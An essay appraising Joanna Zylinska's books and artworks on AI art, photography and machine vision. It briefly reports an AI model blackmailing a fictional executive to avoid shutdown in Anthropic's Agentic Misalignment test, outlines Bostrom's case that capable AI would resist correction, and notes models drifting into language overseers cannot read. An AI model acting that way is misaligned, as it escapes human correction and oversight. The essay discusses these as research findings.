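AI is the subject on which the question of real danger has changed most since Zylinska wrote. In *AI Art* (2020), she accepts that intelligent machines may eventually threaten the species, but calls the exploration of such threats "mainly speculation at this point". She describes AI research as a displacement activity, something to do instead of facing climate change. Her evidence is the physicist Max Tegmark's account of the meeting that founded the Future of Life Institute, which works on risks from technology. Those present agreed to pay attention to climate change, nuclear weapons and biotechnology but to make AI safety their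 first major goal. That ranking doesn't show that they were avoiding climate change, or that they would have worked on it otherwise.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), which Zylinska discusses, Bostrom made a case for taking existential risk from AI seriously (a risk of human extinction, or of permanent loss of humanity's prospects) that doesn't depend on a heaven or a hero. A very capable system can have almost any goal. Whatever the goal, the system will usually get further with it by staying in operation and gaining more money, computing power and influence. Even without malice, a capable system with a slightly wrong goal would therefore have a reason to resist correction. People would have to get the goal right before the system became too strong for them to correct, and nobody yet knows a reliable way to do that.

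Some of this can now be tested by experiment. In June 2025 researchers at the AI company Anthropic published *Agentic Misalignment*, a test of sixteen leading models. In one scenario a model handled a fictional company's email and learned from it that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down. In one version of the test, Anthropic's own Claude Opus 4 tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, though nobody had told it to. The researchers had deliberately left the model few other options, and blackmail in a fictional company is very different from human extinction. Still, the result is an observation of how a machine behaves, and it doesn't depend on the character of whoever reports it. The models may have picked up the behaviour from novels and films about machines that fight for survival. If so, Zylinska is right that these stories matter, though she had a different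 reason in mind.

### A misguided question

*AI Art* is mostly about pictures. It grew out of a talk Zylinska gave at Ars Electronica, the art and technology festival in Linz, whose theme in 2017 was AI. Visitors to such events often ask whether computers can be creative. Zylinska calls the question misguided because people who ask it compare the computer with a human artist who creates alone, without technology, and she thinks no such artist has ever existed.

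Her argument extends Flusser's idea of the photographic programme from photographers to everyone. She argues that people have always made things with tools and by following inherited patterns, and that their bodies follow a programme too, their DNA. She concludes that human activity has always been technical and "to some extent, artificially intelligent". She would rather ask in what way humans can be creative. *We are all machines*, a review in Burlington Contemporary, welcomes this as an alternative to the "ultimately shaky" contest between human ingenuity and the machine. Christian de Mouilpied Sancto's five-page review of the book appeared in the journal *Afterimage* in December 2020.

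All artists work with technology, but that doesn't make them artificially intelligent. A potter depends on a wheel and on thousands of years of other people's pots, yet "artificial intelligence" is an odd name for that dependence, and a term that covers the potter no longer identifies anything specific to computers. Zylinska similarly stretched the word "photography" when she applied it to fossils.

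The question she dismisses is also useful. She quotes the mathematician Marcus du Sautoy, who considers a computer creative if it comes up with something new, surprising and valuable. AlphaGo, Google's program for the board game Go, did this in 2016, when it played a move against the champion Lee Sedol that commentators first took for a mistake.

### Candy Crush

Most of the AI art Zylinska saw did not impress her. For *The Next Rembrandt* (2016), Microsoft and its partners used a program to analyse more than 300 scans of Rembrandt's work, then printed a new portrait in raised ink of a bearded man in a hat and white collar. She calls such work mimicry. Other artists used generative adversarial networks, in which one network makes images, another classifies images as real or generated, and each improves in response to the other. Mike Tyka, a Google scientist, used them to make portraits of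 people who do not exist, and Mario Klingemann made videos of faces dissolving into one another.

Zylinska compares much of this work to the mobile phone game Candy Crush, because it is colourful and endlessly varied, but after a while the variations stop mattering. She calls Tyka, Klingemann and two others "poster boys for AI art as underwritten by Google", though she thanks Klingemann in her acknowledgements for his patience with her on panels they shared. She also wonders whether such images serve what the Italian philosopher Franco Berardi calls "neurototalitarianism", a state in which constant stimulation leaves people too overwhelmed to think. That is a large effect to attribute to images of morphing faces, and she reports nothing about how viewers responded to them. Her simpler complaint, that the pictures are bland and advertise the companies whose tools made them, is much more convincing.

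Zylinska prefers artists who make the technology feel strange again. Lauren McCarthy fitted volunteers' homes with cameras, microphones and remote-controlled switches, then watched the residents and did the work of Amazon's Alexa herself, turning on lights and advising on whether someone needed a haircut. People who happily let a device listen to them began to feel uneasy when a woman listened instead. Trevor Paglen covered a long curved wall at the Barbican in London with some 30,000 photographs from ImageNet, a collection that engineers use to train computers to recognise objects. Zylinska admitted that the wall didn't really expose the collection's bias, but she thought it alerted visitors to a change in how the world is seen.

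### A hundred windows

ImageNet only became useful after tens of thousands of people had labelled its pictures by hand. They worked through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Amazon calls the service "artificial artificial intelligence". Zylinska quotes a study of 2,676 of its workers, who earned a median of about $2 an hour.

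For *View from the Window* (2018) she hired 100 of these workers to take one photograph each of the view from a window in the room they were in. Anyone in a room without a window had to go to the next room that had one. She ruled out old and stock pictures, and asked the workers to make the photograph beautiful by their own idea of beauty. The title refers to Niépce's view from his upper window. Zylinska arranged the results in pairs in an automated photobook, so that what looks like an American suburb may sit beside a street that could be in India.

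According to the book, the task took one or two minutes and paid double the US living wage per hour. The excerpts end with the line "Total HIT value: $35" (a HIT, or "human intelligence task", is Amazon's name for one of these jobs). If that sum covered all the photographs, each worker received 35 cents. For a minute and a half's work, that is $14 an hour, roughly double the federal minimum wage of $7.25 and far better than the usual rate on the platform.

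Zylinska concedes that by using Mechanical Turk she may have helped to keep it respectable. She also claims that the project gives agency and pleasure back to the workers. The instructions did leave them some freedom, but she offers no evidence that they enjoyed it, and she attributes their speed in taking up the task to the money. The photographs are very effective in a more limited way. Each shows a window frame, a curtain, a mosquito net or at least a place where somebody stood, which makes it difficult to think of the workforce as a cloud. In *New book*, her announcement of *AI Art* to a mailing list, Zylinska extends the idea to her readers, saying that they are all joining a "vapour-like global labour force", however creative their jobs.

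She left Goldsmiths for King's in September 2021. The following year, Goldsmiths Press published *The Future of Media*, a collection she edited with colleagues from her former department.

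## King's College London since 2021: machine vision and generative AI

King's announced Zylinska's appointment on 22 September 2021, in *King's appoints new Professor of Media Philosophy and Critical Digital Practice*. She joined the Department of Digital Humanities, where some researchers use computers to study culture and others study computing as a part of culture. Stuart Dunn, the head of department, hoped that her record in digital arts, AI and new media would enrich its research and teaching. Marion Thain, the dean, said that the appointment "cements" the department as a world-leading centre. In *Talking to Joanna Zylinska* (2023), an interview with José Vertedor, Zylinska says that her job title probably sums up her method best, because she combines thinking with making.

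She expects the same of her students. On The Digital Image, a master's course, they make a work with any platform and tools they like and write a research essay about their choices. She encourages them to use AI, more to find out how the models work and where they fail than to produce polished results. She told Pacovsky that she also sets video essays. Some students are nervous because they don't think of themselves as visual people, but she finds their films are much better than their written work.

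In *The Perception Machine*, Zylinska (2023) recalls that Derrida once faced a similar choice in California, when two students handed in videocassettes instead of papers. He rejected the tapes because the pictures had clumsily replaced an argument that belonged in writing. On the master's course, Zylinska asks for an essay alongside the artwork, which answers his objection.

At King's she is also a member of the Creative AI Lab, which Mercedes Bunz and Eva Jäger founded as a collaboration between her department and the Serpentine Galleries in London. Its members study what they call the "backend" of art, meaning the code, data and institutions behind a finished work. They keep a database of tools and texts for people without technical training, and they helped the artist Danielle Brathwaite-Shirley test games that tell Black trans stories. In May 2026 her King's profile listed her as interim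 director of the Centre for Attention Studies, where researchers study distraction in the digital age.

### What the perception machine is

MIT Press published *The Perception Machine* in November 2023 and, unlike her earlier books with the press, made it free to read. The title adapts *The Vision Machine* by the French theorist Paul Virilio. Virilio described how machines had taken over seeing in war, marketing and the courtroom, and he treated the change as a loss. Zylinska values his political criticism but doubts that there was ever a natural way of seeing to lose. She argues that people have always seen with the help of tools and trained habits, and that what is new is how much of the work computers now do.

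She uses "machine" to mean a system rather than a single device, following Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari, French thinkers who applied the word to social as well as technical arrangements. Her perception machine includes the eyes and brains of humans and other animals, the cameras and scanners around them, the data centres connected to the cameras, and the companies and states that use all of these. At a passport gate, for example, a traveller looks into a camera, software compares the face with a stored photograph, and a government has already decided what happens if they don't match. The drawback of such a broad term is that it excludes very little. If the gate wrongly stays shut, the traveller still has to consider the parts of the system separately to find out who is responsible.

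Computation has changed photography, starting with how pictures are taken. Zylinska told Pacovsky that a phone starts recording when its owner gets ready to shoot, and software then composes one picture from the sequence. Other programs later tag the picture, sort it, copy it and compare it with others. What the picture shows often matters less than what it triggers, and scholars call such images "operational".

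She thinks people's way of seeing has changed to match. Most people scan a stream of pictures for similarities and differences, tap to like or not, and move on, which is close to how an image-recognition program works. Owners design restaurants to look good on Instagram. The cosmetic doctor Tijion Esho coined the term "Snapchat dysmorphia" for patients who want surgery to look like their own edited pictures.

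Zylinska calls the result "sensography" because cameras now work with many other sensors. She rode in a self-driving car in China that combined imaging, sensing and modelling to find its way. A screen showed the passengers a three-dimensional model of the street, mainly, she supposed, to reassure them that the machine could see everything properly.

### Whether photography has a future

Zylinska argues that photography "actually is the future", though she does not expect every part of the business to survive. In her view, dealers in Henri Cartier-Bresson prints probably have a few good years left, and wedding photographers should worry about their income. She thinks pictures will continue to be used to shape what people want and expect. She would like photographers to do this deliberately, so that photography moves from keeping memories to "future-making".

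She has made this partly true by definition. In the book, a practice counts as photography if it "remembers and resembles photography" and looks and feels like it to a human observer. A picture that the image generator DALL-E makes from a sentence therefore qualifies, although no light passed through a lens. Under a definition this broad, photography can hardly die out while people still like realistic pictures. The definition also fits badly with her earlier idea of nonhuman photography, which included QR codes, because they don't look like photographs.

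She worries more about who will own the places where people look at things. Near the end of the book she puts on a Meta headset and visits Antarctica and Machu Picchu in a National Geographic app, whose designers stitched the scenery together from about 50,000 still photographs. The app gives her a virtual camera and a magazine assignment, but it only lets her hang her pictures in virtual frames. She finds no easy way to export them and ends up taking screenshots. This minor annoyance illustrates the danger of a privately owned world better than most of her theory does.

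### Teaching machines to see

Many engineers have assumed that seeing starts with simple patterns and builds up to whole objects. Zylinska traces the idea to 1959, when David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel showed spots of light to lightly anaesthetised cats and recorded the activity of single brain cells. The spots had little effect, but some cells fired rapidly in response to the edge of a slide. In 1982 the neuroscientist David Marr described vision as information processing that turns an image into a description of three-dimensional objects.

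Zylinska points out that these cats could not move, and that a drug had immobilised even their eyes. She prefers the approach of Gerald Edelman and George Reeke, who argued in 1990 that the world does not come already sorted into objects. Creatures sort it by moving around and finding out what matters to them, so a fallen log is a seat to a tired walker and an obstacle to a cyclist. This describes animals well, but programs trained on labelled still pictures have become very good at recognising things, so recognition does not always require a moving body.

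Sorting matters most when it is applied to people. The artists Murad Khan and Shinji Toya gradually altered a photograph of a young man until commercial software changed his label from Asian to White. The versions just before and after the change differed by a single pixel. In 2020 the video service Zoom removed a Black academic's head whenever he used a virtual background. Companies usually treat such cases as faults to fix with better data. Zylinska argues that the corrected system may simply be used to watch people more efficiently. That worry is serious for police cameras, but it applies less to Zoom, where the academic only wanted his head to stay visible.

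Zylinska opens her chapter on machine vision with stills from *Neuromatic* (2020), her video made from historical and contemporary pictures of eyes and brains in the Wellcome Collection, a British repository of medical images. She animated the pictures with BigGAN, a generative adversarial network, through the website Artbreeder. The title joins "neuro" to *mati*, the modern Greek word for eye, and echoes "automatic". She made the video to ask whether vision itself works like a machine, a likeness that a network trained on grids of numbers can suggest but can't test. King's later showed it in *Bringing the Human to the Artificial*, an eight-week exhibition at its Bush House building. *Inspirational, informative and thought-provoking*, the university's account of its AI festival, mentions the exhibition.

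Zylinska's 2021 film *A Gift of the World (Oedipus on the Jetty)* remakes Chris Marker's *La Jetée*, a story told in still photographs about a man who travels through time after a world war. She used a neural network to rework the stills. GPT-2, an early language model, generated a new script from the film's opening line, and the characters' pronouns kept changing. Zylinska welcomed the confusion because it turned a story about a male saviour into a version of her feminist counterapocalypse. She told Vertedor that she likes what the artist David Young calls "little AI", technology imperfect enough to reveal its problems. Its appeal is brief because newer models make fewer of these mistakes.

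### In the loop

In *AI Art*, Zylinska compared much early AI art to Candy Crush. She returned to those artists in "Art in the age of artificial intelligence", an essay published in *Science* in July 2023, and reused some of its ideas the following year. In *After AI Art*, Zylinska (2024) says that Tyka, Klingemann and others presented their networks' distorted pictures as machine "hallucinations". She describes these images as statistical analysis "gone (somewhat) wrong" and says the artists were happy to keep the errors.

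Up to this point the article repeats the criticism in her book, but Zylinska then says it is time to move on from those works and from criticism of them, including her own. She borrows the artist Helena Sarin's remark that nearly everybody is now "in the loop with AI". By this Zylinska means that the technology already affects how people translate, make pictures and choose what to watch, so a critic can no longer judge it from outside. She thinks better art deals with that situation. One of her examples is *Newly Forgotten Technologies*, for which Wesley Goatley left smart speakers on piles of soil, as if they were already rubbish from the past.

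Zylinska's tone has changed more than her taste in art. In 2020 she already preferred artists who made household technology feel strange, and Goatley's speakers would have fitted into the earlier book. She also thinks that Britain can ask awkward questions about AI because it has less at stake than the United States and depends less on big technology companies. That overlooks the industry in London, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters.

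The article ends with a short video she made in 2023, *After AI Art, Art*, in which three AI-generated avatars talk about the art of the future. GPT-4, ChatGPT and Zylinska wrote their lines, and viewers have to guess who wrote which. Her one clue is that some of the lines also appear in the article, which she promises contains no text written by a model, so those lines must be hers.

Also in 2024, she published *Diffused Seeing* in the journal *Media Theory*. The article turns from art to how generative AI challenges ideas about knowledge, the "epistemological challenge" of its subtitle. The title recalls diffusion models, which make a picture by starting with random noise and removing it step by step. A year later, she cited the article when she wrote that AI can recognise patterns, make decisions and, "some claim", understand.

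### Flowers on very large screens

Her biggest change was to defend some of the most popular AI art. In *Bio-AI*, Zylinska (2025) discusses installations that surround visitors with moving colours, often in the shape of flowers or corals. She calls the way they make data appear alive "data animism". Animism means treating animals, plants or objects as beings with feelings, and she thinks visitors do something similar when they stand in front of these screens and feel more alive themselves.

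Her main example is the artist Refik Anadol. *The Perception Machine* already describes favourably his *Archive Dreaming* (2017), which presented 1.7 million photographs and documents from an Istanbul archive on curved screens. She found the work "strangely soothing". In 2024 the Serpentine, her lab's partner, showed his *Echoes of the Earth*, with images generated from data about plants, fungi and animals at more than sixteen rainforest sites.

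A critic writing as Ultra in the *Post-AI Journal of Art* called the whole style "pixel dust" and complained that artists spend a great deal of money on floating pixels and get a "flattened, dead aesthetic". Others have compared Anadol's work to lava lamps and screensavers. Zylinska made a similar comparison in 2023, when she told Vertedor that early AI art lay somewhere between a screensaver and a picture for a meditation app.

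She answers that such critics judge the pictures and overlook their effect on viewers. Visitors fall into a half-meditative state and adjust their movements to the flow on the screen. She argues that the first cinema audiences enjoyed films in much the same way. Before about 1906, most films had little story, and people went to see things move, such as a train arriving or two cats boxing. She thinks AI installations have taken over cinema's role of letting a crowd feel movement together, now that people mostly watch films at home or on phones.

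The comparison is attractive, but there is little evidence for it. Zylinska reports no interviews with visitors. She repeats the story that the Lumière brothers' film of a train caused a dramatic reaction, although the film historian Martin Loiperdinger has argued that the famous panic is a legend. She also hopes that feeling alive will lead visitors to feel responsible for other living things, but concedes that very few will.

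Her best example is Anna Ridler's quieter *Mosaic Virus* (2018–19). Ridler photographed and labelled 10,000 tulips herself, then trained a network on them. The price of Bitcoin controls the stripes on the generated petals. In the seventeenth century, Dutch buyers paid enormous sums for striped tulips without knowing that a virus caused the stripes and weakened the plants. The work is a clever comment on speculation, but it doesn't help defend Anadol against the charge of empty spectacle, because nobody had made that charge against Ridler.

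Zylinska defends Anadol only in part. She asks whether celebrating rainforests with industrial-scale computing resembles the carbon offsets that technology companies buy, and she admits that some installations are only corporate branding. In a note she explains that her earlier criticism was "unsparing" and that she now looks for possibilities, even minor ones, inside a system that nobody can leave. She has also made *Les Fleurs du métal* (2024), a music video based on Baudelaire's poems *Les Fleurs du mal* and created with several AI models.

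*Animating Data*, Zylinska's abstract for a talk at the 2026 TechArt conference, discusses the same artists but gives more weight to bodily sensation and to a doubt about the word "us". If AI art makes "us" feel alive, she asks, who belongs to that group, and which forms of life lose out? This is a good question for Anadol, whose audience sees the rainforest data in London.

### Beyond the panic

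Zylinska spoke on the King's panel at Science Gallery London on 16 January 2024. According to *King's academics and industry experts discuss developing AI* (2024), she called for people to "move beyond the panic" about AI. She reminded the audience that many nineteenth-century intellectuals expected photography to end painting. Painters had to rethink their art, she said, and impressionism, cubism and surrealism followed.

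Painting survived, but the painters of miniature portraits largely lost their trade to the camera. Zylinska takes such losses seriously, and told Vertedor that she did not want to let companies "off the hook" for using artists' work without payment. The comparison is also only about art, and doesn't help answer whether a model could help someone build a weapon or whether people could keep control of a much more capable one.

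She has become more specific about what should be done. In the same interview she dismisses most corporate "AI ethics" as a way for companies to tick a box and carry on, and says regulation would work better. She names the European Union, the US Congress and trade unions as bodies that could tell companies to stop. This partly answers the old complaint that her ethics offers nothing to policymakers, though she leaves the content of the rules to others.

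The danger she describes most concretely is surveillance. A British university that owed her a fee asked her to submit her passport to a private company's automated system. She told Pacovsky that little depended on the result, but that similar systems can deny people access with no right of appeal, and that the most vulnerable usually suffer first. British law does let people contest some important decisions that software makes without human involvement, but this right is of little use to someone who doesn't know that a machine made the decision.

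Her position on extinction has also changed. In 2020 she called threats from intelligent machines "mainly speculation", but *Bio-AI* lists "the threat of human extinction" among justifiable concerns. She argues that AI already affects who and what survives, through the energy and minerals it uses and through automated policing. She contrasts this with "some dystopian, science-fictional future" and is not thinking of a machine that turns on its makers. But both dangers could be real, since a data centre that drains a river now could later run an uncontrollable model.

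She comes closest to describing that second danger when she talks about language. Some models, she told Pacovsky, might eventually bypass human perception and understanding and develop a form of communication that makes sense only to them. She called this "interesting" and did not present it as a threat. In an early example from 2017, Facebook researchers trained two programs to bargain over books, hats and balls, and found that their English drifted away from anything a person would say. The drift did no harm, and the researchers prevented it by keeping one program fixed. Such drift would be much harder to stop in a system that people rely on, especially if nobody could read the messages well enough to notice a problem.
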